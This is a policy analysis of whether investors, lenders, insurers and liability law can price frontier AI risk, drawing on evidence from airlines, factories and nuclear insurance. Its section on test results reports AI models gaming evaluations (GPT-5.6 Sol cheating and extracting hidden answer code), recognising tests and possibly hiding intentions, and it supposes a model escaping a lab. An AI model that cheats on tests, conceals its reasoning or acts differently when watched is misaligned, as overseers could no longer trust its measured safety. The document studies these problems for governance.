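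### What financial pressure did to safety in other industries

Airlines had fewer accidents after more profitable years. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. She controlled for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes in aviation over time. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures.

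The link became stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, which makes it less likely that good management explained both the profits and the safety. The effect seemed strongest at the smaller airlines, and she found no clear effect at the largest. The largest airlines may have found it easier to raise money, or the aviation regulator may have inspected them more strictly.

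Other evidence suggests that the danger is greatest when a company is close to a target. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes research on 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. For every 10% that an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, the likelihood of an accident was 7% lower. An airline far short of its goal was therefore safer than one just short of it, which is hard to explain by a shortage of money alone.

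Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found a similar pattern in workplace injuries. They matched injury records with analysts' earnings forecasts for 868 American companies from 2002 to 2011. Injury rates were about 12% higher at companies that met or just beat the forecasts than at other companies. The extra injuries went along with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. In their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), they illustrate the pressure on managers with eBay, whose share price fell 22% after its fourth-quarter 2004 results missed the consensus forecast by one cent.

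The same research contains some of the best evidence in favour of safety-linked pricing. The link between earnings targets and injuries was weaker in states where injuries added more to a company's workers' compensation costs, the cost of insuring employees against injury at work. It was also weaker in heavily unionised industries and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. A price on injuries, created by state law rather than by investors, seems to have protected workers while managers were trying to meet a financial target.

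Debt is similarly associated with injuries. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) analysed 43,721 yearly workplace records from 2,251 American companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt-to-assets ratio was 22 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. That difference is larger than existing estimates of how much a safety inspection ending in a fine reduces injuries.

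A badly run company might both injure its workers and borrow heavily, so the researchers also looked at three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons that probably had nothing to do with safety:

- In 2004, a temporary tax cut let companies bring foreign profits home at a rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- In 2007 and 2008, the credit crisis hit companies whose loans happened to be due.
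- Swings in the oil price changed how much cash oil companies had for their other businesses.

They estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduces injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. The oil test included only 150 affected workplaces, at 19 companies, and none of the three tests was a true experiment. An earlier, smaller study by Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. But a company can cut safety spending in ways that injure people without breaking a rule.

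Shareholders do not seem to have profited from the injuries, since an injury rate one standard deviation higher was associated with a 6.1% lower company value. This looks more like a company short of cash cutting spending that pays off slowly than a deliberate gamble with lenders' money. Cohn and Wardlaw mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board blamed the explosion partly on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

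Financial pressure can harm customers as well as workers. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a higher chance of financial distress, were more likely to recall products and had more frequent and more severe recalls. To test whether financial pressure caused the recalls, they used two sudden drops in cash flow that hit whole industries. They also found more recalls at companies with a lot of debt due when the financial crisis began.

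Lenders who intervene may make a company less safe. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplace safety deteriorates after a company breaches a covenant and its creditors press it to cut costs. A safety covenant could likewise make a lab less safe if the lender responded to a breach by demanding savings.

Frontier labs in late 2026 generally have enough money, so mining during a price boom may be a closer comparison. A higher metal price gives a mine more to spend on safety, but it also makes every hour of lost production more expensive. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) used changes in world prices to test which effect was stronger in American metal mines. Injuries and safety violations rose substantially when prices did, although extra cash by itself reduced injuries. A lab's investors may likewise give it plenty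 of money for testing while customer demand increases the revenue it loses with each week of testing.

Attention from financial markets can also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds that companies followed by more stock analysts have lower injury rates, especially where internal oversight is weak and few workers belong to unions. Managers are also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls when more analysts are present. This is compatible with the results on earnings forecasts, since analysts may improve safety by asking questions and damage it by issuing forecasts that managers feel they have to meet.

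### Why private equity owners had opposite effects

Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) studied patients in about 1,700 American nursing homes that these firms bought. The nursing homes took in healthier patients after the purchase, which would have hidden any decline in care. To correct for this, the study used how far patients lived from the nearest nursing home owned by private equity, which influences where they go but should not affect how ill they are. It estimates that private equity ownership raised the death rate among short-stay Medicare patients by 11%. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also declined.

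Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found the opposite for employees. Injury rates fell substantially, and stayed lower, after private equity firms bought publicly traded American companies. They attribute this to managers no longer having to meet short-term earnings targets, which let them concentrate on running the business better. Buyouts normally add debt, which Cohn and Wardlaw had earlier linked to more injuries, so the relief from those targets would have had to outweigh the effect of the debt.

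Who pays for the harm may also help explain the difference. An injured worker costs an employer money in compensation, lost production and recruitment. A nursing home loses much less when a patient dies after poor care, because patients and their families find it hard to judge quality in advance and Medicare pays most of the bill for short stays. Many potential victims of an AI accident are in an even weaker position than the patients, because they have no dealings with the lab.

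### Whether investors who own the whole market restrain it

One counterargument is that an accident at one lab could cost large funds more through their other holdings than through the lab itself. The month's delay in the previous section's example cost a lab $550 million. Suppose the delay reduces the chance of an accident that would take $30 billion off the lab's value and $750 billion off the value of other companies. An investor who owned only the lab would want the delay if it cut the chance of the accident by more than 1.8 percentage points, while an investor who owned an equal fraction of every company would want it for a cut of only 0.07 points.

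Such an investor also has little financial stake in which lab wins the race. If Anthropic takes a customer from Google, a fund that owns equal fractions of both gains about as much as it loses. But the fund may own no OpenAI shares, because the company is still private, while it owns Nvidia, Broadcom and other suppliers whose sales depend on labs expanding. It also owns the businesses that expect AI to raise their profits. Considering its holdings across the whole market, the fund could reasonably conclude that labs should move faster. Harm also affects the value of its portfolio only by reducing company profits, which leaves out much of what people fear from AI.

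Holding many companies can make an investor more willing to take risks. A venture capital fund with stakes in 50 start-ups can profit even if most of them fail, as long as a few become enormously valuable, so it may welcome gambles that would frighten a founder with everything in one company. Diversification encourages caution only about accidents that damage many of the investor's holdings at once.

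Climate change is a reasonable test of whether owners of the whole market act on this interest, because one company's emissions can harm many others. *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (Azar, Duro and colleagues, 2021) examined the three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. The managers focused their private discussions on big polluters in which they had large stakes, and companies in which they owned more shares tended to emit less afterwards. In 2021 their votes helped Engine No. 1, a hedge fund that owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, put three directors on the oil company's board.

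BlackRock's voting reports show that its support for environmental and social shareholder proposals fell from 47% in the 2021 season to about 4% in 2024. BlackRock said that many of the later proposals demanded too much or had no economic merit, and it was also under political attack in the United States for its climate policies. It owned much the same broad range of companies in both years, so broad ownership was evidently not enough to keep it voting for such proposals.

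A fund manager has only a weak incentive of its own to prevent AI accidents. Suppose a manager holds 7% of the stock market for its clients and charges them 0.05% a year. If an AI accident reduced the market's value by $750 billion, the clients would lose $52.5 billion, and the manager would lose about $26 million a year in fees. An index fund also has to buy a company's shares at the market price once the company is in the index, so it cannot demand a discount from a dangerous lab, though it can vote and complain. The best-known investor intervention at a frontier lab so far was at OpenAI in November 2023, when investors pressed for the return of a dismissed chief executive.

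### Which of these findings apply to AI labs

The pressure to reach a financial target applies to AI labs most directly. Anthropic now has stock analysts' forecasts to meet, and it would pay more interest on Broadcom's convertible notes if it missed the notes' revenue conditions. This gives its managers a strong reason to bring a release forward when revenue is slightly behind, even apart from the effect on their shares or bonuses. Labs can also easily save money on safety work, as Cohn and Wardlaw argue factories can.

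Cash shortages are less relevant for now, at least at Anthropic, whose reserves exceed the computing bills due over the next year. If revenue stalled, though, those bills would strain its budget much as debt repayments strain a factory's.

The largest airlines in Rose's study may have stayed safe in bad years because a regulator was watching them. Labs face less regulatory oversight. According to Bengio and colleagues, most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI are still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices law.

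Labs do not have a long record of frequent, countable accidents. Rose's data contained roughly 980 airline accidents, and the estimated effect of profits in her basic analysis was still only just distinguishable from chance. If five labs each had one serious accident a year, it would take almost two centuries to collect as many. A 10% increase in the risk of a serious AI accident could therefore matter a great deal and still be undetectable in the data.

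Most of the harm in the factory studies also consisted of injuries such as sprains, bruises and cuts, and financial pressure might not have the same effect on rare disasters. The airline results and the worn valve at Texas City suggest that it can, but neither shows how large the effect would be at a lab.

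## The case that pricing works only where the law makes labs pay for harm

Investors and lenders charge a company for the risk of losses it might bear. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on third parties, and it becomes a loss to the lab only if the law makes the lab pay. Even then, a lab cannot pay more than it owns. If these three premises are right, a lab's cost of capital should reflect little of its worst risks until the law makes the lab liable for the harm and ensures that somebody can pay.

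Funds that own the whole stock market are a partial exception, since an accident at one lab could damage their other holdings, but their managers gain little by trying to prevent one. Customers are another exception for some kinds of accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from those that hurt outsiders. If a coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down a client's platform, the client can leave or demand a lower price, so the developer has a reason to be careful even without a lawsuit. Outsiders have no business to withdraw if a model copies itself out of the lab during testing and commits cybercrimes against them.

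The law already makes labs pay for some harm to outsiders. For example, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit. Victims of a catastrophe could find it harder to win compensation, especially if many AI agents from different developers contributed and no one could show which caused the damage.

### Why a lab may owe more than it can pay

A company is "judgment proof" when it cannot fully pay the damages it owes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed how this affects the incentive to prevent accidents.

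Suppose a lab has $100 billion in assets, and its next model has a 0.5% chance of causing $750 billion of damage to other people. A $1 billion precaution would reduce that chance to 0.2%. It is worth taking because it prevents $2.25 billion of damage on average. But if legal damages are all the lab would lose in an accident, its own saving depends on how much the law can make it pay.

| What the lab pays for | Average saving from the precaution |
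|---|---|
| Nothing, because it is not liable | $0 |
| Damage up to the $100 billion it owns | $300 million |
| The same, plus $20 billion of accurately priced insurance | $360 million |
| All $750 billion | $2.25 billion |

Only full payment makes the precaution worth $1 billion to the lab. It would need about $333 billion at stake to break even.

Compulsory insurance is the textbook remedy. An insurer that expects to pay for the damage charges for it in advance, and the lab owes the premium whether or not the accident happens. The table uses $20 billion because *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives that as the most one company can insure commercially. That much cover hardly changes the lab's incentive to prevent a $750 billion accident.

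However, the economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that a company facing bankruptcy may spend more on safety, because the money would otherwise go to its victims. The effect is small when an accident is unlikely, so it doesn't help much with rare catastrophes.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines whether a $20 billion liability would bankrupt each of the leading developers. It concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, while many start-ups could not. Anthropic and OpenAI were uncertain cases because they might have been able to raise the money if their investors did not panic.

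Those judgments date from 2025, when Anthropic was valued at about $60 billion. By the end of September 2026, its cash and short-term investments could have paid $20 billion more than six times over, but not $750 billion. Victims could not rely on its stock market value of about $2 trillion, because the shares would fall as soon as investors learned of the claims. The suppliers and landlords who hold Anthropic's long-term computing contracts would also compete with victims for what was left.

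The limit on what a lab can pay therefore matters mainly for the largest disasters. Clear liability for an accident that did $50 billion of damage would now give Anthropic's shareholders a strong reason for caution, with or without insurance.

### How insurers can make their customers safer

Insurance is a good test of whether pricing risk changes behaviour. A company that can pass its losses to an insurer has less reason to avoid them, a problem called moral hazard. Insurance makes the company safer only if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk more than make up for this.

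Insurers can reduce risk by charging riskier customers more, leaving customers to pay part of each loss, and inspecting their premises. They can also require particular precautions and refuse cover to companies that won't take them. Some pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws. American car insurers, for example, lobbied for compulsory airbags.

All of this depends on whether insurers can observe how careful a customer is. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory cover tends to reduce risk when they can and to weaken the incentive for care when they cannot. In that case, it may be better to require companies to hold enough assets to pay for the harm themselves. Either requirement can also keep out companies with little money, which in AI would favour the largest labs.

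Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers use these tools well. *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) compares insurers to regulators, because both must work out how harm happens and which precautions are worthwhile. *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (Abraham and Schwarcz, 2022) is more sceptical, arguing that an insurer that spends money making a customer safer may not get it back, because a rival can then offer that customer a lower premium. Competing insurers may also charge too little to win business.

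The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that insurers specialising in one industry can be quite effective. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that most of the well-known successes involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers. Those customers keep the savings from fewer accidents and have reason to watch one another.

A liability insurer can also save money without preventing any harm. It pays only when its customer loses or settles a claim, so it gains as much from a good legal defence as from a safer product. The legal rule affects which it prefers. Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if it was careless, and courts often judge that by comparing it with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry might then prefer standards to stay low. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm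 it causes however careful it was, so lawyers have less to argue about and preventing accidents becomes the better investment.

### What insurance has done in other industries

Workers' compensation comes closest to a working system of safety-linked pricing. American employers must generally insure against injuries at work, and insurers adjust the premiums of all but the smallest employers for their past claims, a practice called experience rating. A factory with a multiplier of 1.2 pays $1.2 million for coverage that would cost an average factory $1 million. Caskey and Ozel's findings suggest that this pricing protects workers, but experience rating relies on injuries being frequent. A few years of claims give some indication of a factory's safety, but a dangerous lab could go a decade without a catastrophe.

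In one study of American drivers, those who let their car insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. But they were already safer than average when they signed up, so the drivers who most needed monitoring were less likely to get it. If safety-linked pricing were voluntary, riskier labs could likewise be less likely to sign up.

Nuclear power resembles frontier AI more closely, because its accidents are rare and potentially enormous. Federal rules require each large American nuclear site to carry $500 million of private liability cover, which it buys from a single specialist insurer, American Nuclear Insurers. The insurer's nuclear engineers inspect the plants, and it adjusts each premium according to what they find. If an accident costs more than $500 million, every reactor operator in the country must contribute, up to about $166 million per reactor.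 These contributions bring the total cover to roughly $16 billion and give each operator a financial interest in the others' safety. But government inspectors also work at every plant, so it is hard to tell how much of the industry's safety is due to its insurer.

In the research that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* collects, the effect of insurance on pollution depends on the size of the accident. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies more careless, and at best helped a little. Insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, appears to have reduced it. One likely reason is that a large possible payout justifies the cost of inspecting the customer. People in the industry told the paper's author that insurers pay far more attention to policies worth over about $100 million.

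Insurance for company directors is a less encouraging example. It may be the closest to what a lab would buy, because it covers decisions made by senior managers. Baker and Griffith's *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2006) found that these insurers priced the risk of misconduct but did little to monitor or prevent it.

Some insurers have helped their customers hide problems. After a data breach, cyber insurers often bring in lawyers whose involvement keeps damaging findings confidential, according to research by Schwarcz and Wolff. This protects the customer in court but makes it harder for anyone else to learn from the breach. A lab's insurer could do the same after a dangerous test result.

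### What cover AI companies can buy now

American insurers spent 2026 preparing to exclude AI from ordinary policies. In January, Verisk, whose standard wording many of them use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Depending on the version, they remove cover for injury, property damage, or claims such as defamation. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

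Insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by the middle of the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing only gives an insurer permission to use the wording, although Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, describes the exclusions as in force. Jergler (2026) reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that one of the people who wrote Verisk's exclusions said in July that he did not know how many insurers had adopted them. AIG, one of the largest insurers to ask for an exclusion, told the Illinois regulator that it had no plans to use it immediately.

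Unlike safety-linked pricing, a blanket exclusion treats careful and careless customers alike. Insurers mostly fear that a fault in one widely used model will lead to thousands of claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. If 10,000 businesses that used the same faulty model each claimed $1 million, the total would be $10 billion.

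A few insurers now sell policies written specifically for AI, and some tie coverage to a safety standard. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, for example, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against a standard, AIUC-1. This is a small example of insurers pricing AI safety, but the customers are mainly businesses that sell or use agents. Some of the new policies also cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, or exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, according to Bloomberg Law. A black-box exclusion would rule out most of a frontier lab's products.

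National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that the exclusions will spread to directors' liability insurance. Without that insurance, a lab's directors could have more to lose personally from a reckless release, although companies usually promise to pay their directors' legal costs.

The labs' own insurance is small for their size. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported in October 2025, citing the Financial Times, that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. That is less than a single nuclear site must carry. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money for claims, and Anthropic was already using its own funds to help pay its $1.5 billion settlement.

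Paying claims with investors' money creates no moral hazard, because shareholders bear every dollar of damages and so keep their incentive to be careful. A lab as rich as Anthropic can also cover bigger losses this way than an insurer would. But no outsider inspects the lab and can refuse to insure it.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. Anthropic also says it may be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all", according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are not forecasts,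 but they are consistent with what insurers have said.

### Whether compulsory insurance would restrain frontier labs

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* sets two conditions for insurance to reduce harm. Something must be making companies less careful than they should be, and insurers must be able and willing to correct it. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from more demand for AI insurance, although the company did not fund the research.

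He finds several problems at frontier labs that insurers could correct. The labs are racing for market share, and their founders tend to be optimists. Each lab pays the full cost of its safety research while its rivals share the benefits, and each could damage the whole industry's reputation with one accident. He was surprised to conclude that being judgment proof, or unable to pay for the harm they cause, is a smaller problem than these. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents.

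If he is right about that, a premium alone is unlikely to change much either. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at 6% to 10% of the sum insured, at least 12 times the usual rate for cyber insurance. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, or a little more than a day of Anthropic's recent revenue. In the earlier example, a month's delay for extra testing cost a lab $550 million, so the lab would still lose money by waiting even if the insurer waived the whole premium.

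Refusing cover would be far more powerful than changing the premium. If the law required insurance before a lab could train or release a model, an insurer's refusal would stop the lab from doing either. The insurer would then act more like a licensing authority than a lender adjusting its rate, and it could demand inspections and precautions in return for a policy.

Trout argues that whether the insurance requirement worked would depend on its details. He expects little from a law that made many companies buy modest cover for all sorts of AI accidents. He thinks insurers would exclude catastrophic risks if they could, and wait for claims before studying the rest. The largest companies would insure themselves through captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent and so share its interests.

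Trout recommends instead that only the few developers at the frontier be required to insure, and only against specific catastrophes. They would need at least $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer, and captive insurers, which the labs would own themselves, would not count. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell policies much above $500 million, so governments would have to help create a new insurer. Trout would encourage the labs to form a mutual insurer and threaten to make the insurance industry form a joint one if the labs didn't.

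A mutual insurer would give labs a shared interest in preventing accidents and a way to fund research together. But it would have only a handful of members, all of which want to release models. Under a negligence rule, they could also gain by keeping the industry's standards low, which is one reason Trout favours strict liability.

Insurers would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. They have priced nuclear accidents reasonably well, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 surprised them, and affordable terrorism cover largely disappeared until the government stepped in. Trout concludes that insurers cope with dangers they have thought about, even when the odds are very uncertain, but do badly with ones they haven't. He does not estimate how much safer his plan would make frontier AI.

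### The government as insurer of last resort

No private insurer could pay for a disaster that cost trillions of dollars, and nobody could compensate the victims of human extinction. One response, proposed by Gabriel Weil, is for courts to award punitive damages on top of compensation when a lab causes a limited accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. Labs would then have a financial reason to prevent these smaller accidents, which they would survive and have to pay for.

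In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) objects that this would stretch American law and might be unconstitutional. Courts would have to guess how closely each accident was related to a catastrophe, and labs might decide that spending on good lawyers protects them more reliably than spending on safety. He proposes that the government charge developers for the risk in advance, through a fee on each training run above a certain size, and take on the liability for disasters too large to insure.

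In its simplest form, the fee would be the chance of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do. If a training run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the fee would be $100 million. A month's delay costs the lab $550 million, so delaying would lose it money even if the delay removed the danger entirely. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the fee would be $1 billion, and a month's delay that cut the chance by 60% would save the lab $600 million, more than the delay cost.

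The government would estimate the damage, and a regular survey of experts, including the labs' own, would estimate the chances. To encourage honest answers, Trout would pay respondents using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each possible answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

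score = log(share who gave the answer ÷ share predicted to give it)

If 30% of experts chose "1 in 10,000" when the typical prediction was 15%, everyone who chose it would score log 2, a positive reward. Experts who chose an answer rarer than predicted would lose points. In theory, experts do best by telling the truth if they expect most others to do so. Labs would still want to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a lab's own estimates when setting its fee and having independent experts greatly outnumber the labs' own experts.

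The fees could help pay for safety research. Labs would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more to those with many contributors. Under the formula he borrows, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four labs each gave a project $1 million, it would receive $16 million in total, including $12 million of public money. If one lab gave the whole $4 million, the government would add nothing.

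The plan avoids the $20 billion limit on private insurance, and because labs would pay before any disaster, it would work even for one that left nobody to sue. But it may not reward labs for taking precautions. Trout criticises the fees the American government once charged nuclear plants for similar protection, because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, so operators had no reason to run their plants more carefully. His own fee would depend on how much computing a lab used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. Unless the survey also judged each lab's precautions, a lab could lower its fee by training a smaller model but not by testing a large one more thoroughly.

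The fee would also be only as accurate as the experts' estimates. If they put the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster at 1 in 100,000, the lab would pay $10 million, which it would hardly notice. At 1 in 1,000, it would pay $1 billion.

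## Whether AI safety can be measured well enough to price

Surveying experts is one way to put a number on danger. A lender or insurer would more likely use numbers that already exist, such as test results, audit findings, outside ratings and incident counts. Before money can depend on one of these, it has to meet five requirements:

1. Both sides can work out the result from the contract's wording.
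2. Someone other than the lab can check it.
3. It gets worse when the lab becomes more dangerous.
4. The lab can't easily improve it without becoming safer.
5. The lab doesn't gain by hiding problems or by not looking for them.

No existing safety metric meets all five, although a careful contract could fix some of the faults.

### Test results

A common measure of what an AI model can do is its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The test uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same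 basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

The result depended on how METR counted the cheating. Suppose a lab with $36 billion of debt had agreed to pay an extra 25 basis points if its newest model's time horizon exceeded 15 hours.

| How cheating attempts count | Estimated time horizon | Extra interest |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | None |
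| Not at all | 71 hours | $90 million a year |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | $90 million a year |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. Even under its usual rule, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, which includes the 15-hour limit. A contract could settle the payment by specifying the rule in advance, but the estimate could still be wrong. Under the usual rule, a model that cheats more gets a shorter time horizon, so the lab could pay less because its model cheats.

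METR used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That is a sensible method for an expert, but a lender and a lab could argue over the conclusion for months.

Customers pay for a long time horizon, which also makes a model potentially more dangerous. The actual danger depends on the safeguards and the model's tendencies. Alignment evaluations try to measure those tendencies by giving a model chances to misbehave and counting how often it does. The results are closer to what a lender would want to know, but models can often detect that they are being tested.

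In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model on how reliably it rated tests as more test-like than real conversations, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family. Even this measurement was sensitive to method, as questions that worked well for one model could be nearly useless for another. In addition, 11% of the variation in the models' answers about real conversations depended on which AI had written the replies.

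*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it, and Li and colleagues did not measure whether the models did. But they cite experiments in which altering a model's internal signals of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour.

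Some evaluators have already concluded that they cannot rely on their results. According to Transformer, Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and concluded that the model's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model so often recognised the tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of another frontier model for the same reason. A contract would need to specify what the lab pays when the evaluator declines to give a result.

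More realistic tests help. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated a coding agent working inside an AI company, and models considered whether they were being tested much less often than in the standard version of the software. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Charging labs for observed misbehaviour could also reward a lab whose models hide it. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the models could have learned to evade detection. METR also credits OpenAI for not training the model against its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A lab charged for every suspicious line of reasoning would be tempted to do that training, and could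 end up with a model that hides its intentions.

Tests also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September. By 22 September, OpenAI had corrected some health results because of a misconfigured test and updated some alignment evaluations. It had also dropped two older tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models had nearly perfect scores. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones. A five-year loan tied to such tests would outlast many of them, and the lender would have to negotiate each replacement with a lab that knew far more about the subject.

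### Audits of a lab's own framework

An auditor can more easily check whether a lab kept its promises than judge whether its models are safe, but each lab writes its own promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks in which twelve companies describe how they will test for severe risks and respond to them. Nine of the companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and eight state when they would halt development. The frameworks also differ in the risks they cover. Google DeepMind's included harmful manipulation, while OpenAI's tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Both companies could pass their audits even though only Google DeepMind had promised to look for manipulation.

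Most of the thresholds are also written in words rather than numbers. One of Anthropic's was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. Two competent auditors could disagree about what counts as significant, especially if millions of dollars of interest depended on the answer.

A lab can also pass more easily by weakening its safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach a danger limit. A lender could prevent this by holding a lab to the framework in force when it signed the loan, but that framework would not cover dangers that nobody had foreseen.

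### Outside ratings

The index could be used for pricing because it gives each company a single score. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and from a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F, each in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators within each domain as they chose. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

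Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 out of 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral scored lowest, with 0.33.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |

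Anthropic and OpenAI have the same grades for assessing dangerous capabilities and for preparing to control much more powerful AI, probably the two domains that matter most for a catastrophe. Anthropic's lead comes from the other four domains, and the widest gap is in governance. A lender that gave Anthropic a discount for its overall score would mostly be rewarding how the company is run, what it publishes and how its products perform on safety benchmarks. These may well make a catastrophe less likely, but the index can't show by how much.

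The scores depend heavily on judgment. The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so a lender could not see how much the experts disagreed. The institute also cannot independently verify what the companies claim. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but between editions the institute added two indicators and an expert joined the panel, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to OpenAI's conduct.

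Averaging the domains also lets a lab offset a one-grade fall in existential safety with a one-grade rise in information sharing. The lab could achieve part of that rise by publishing more documents, and one of the indicators is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Rewarding openness is useful because it gives labs a reason to disclose, but it makes the score a worse measure of danger.

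### How much raters disagree

Investors have had a similar problem with ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance record. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters' scores for the same 924 companies. The correlation between any two raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99.

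To find out why, they sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories. They found that 56% of the disagreement came from measuring the same thing differently. For example, one rater might judge how a company treats its workers by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. A further 38% came from covering different topics, and only 6% from giving them different weights. Agreeing on the weights would therefore have done little to reduce the disagreement. AI safety measurement already has both of the larger problems, since METR's three ways of counting cheating measure the same thing differently and the labs' frameworks cover different dangers.

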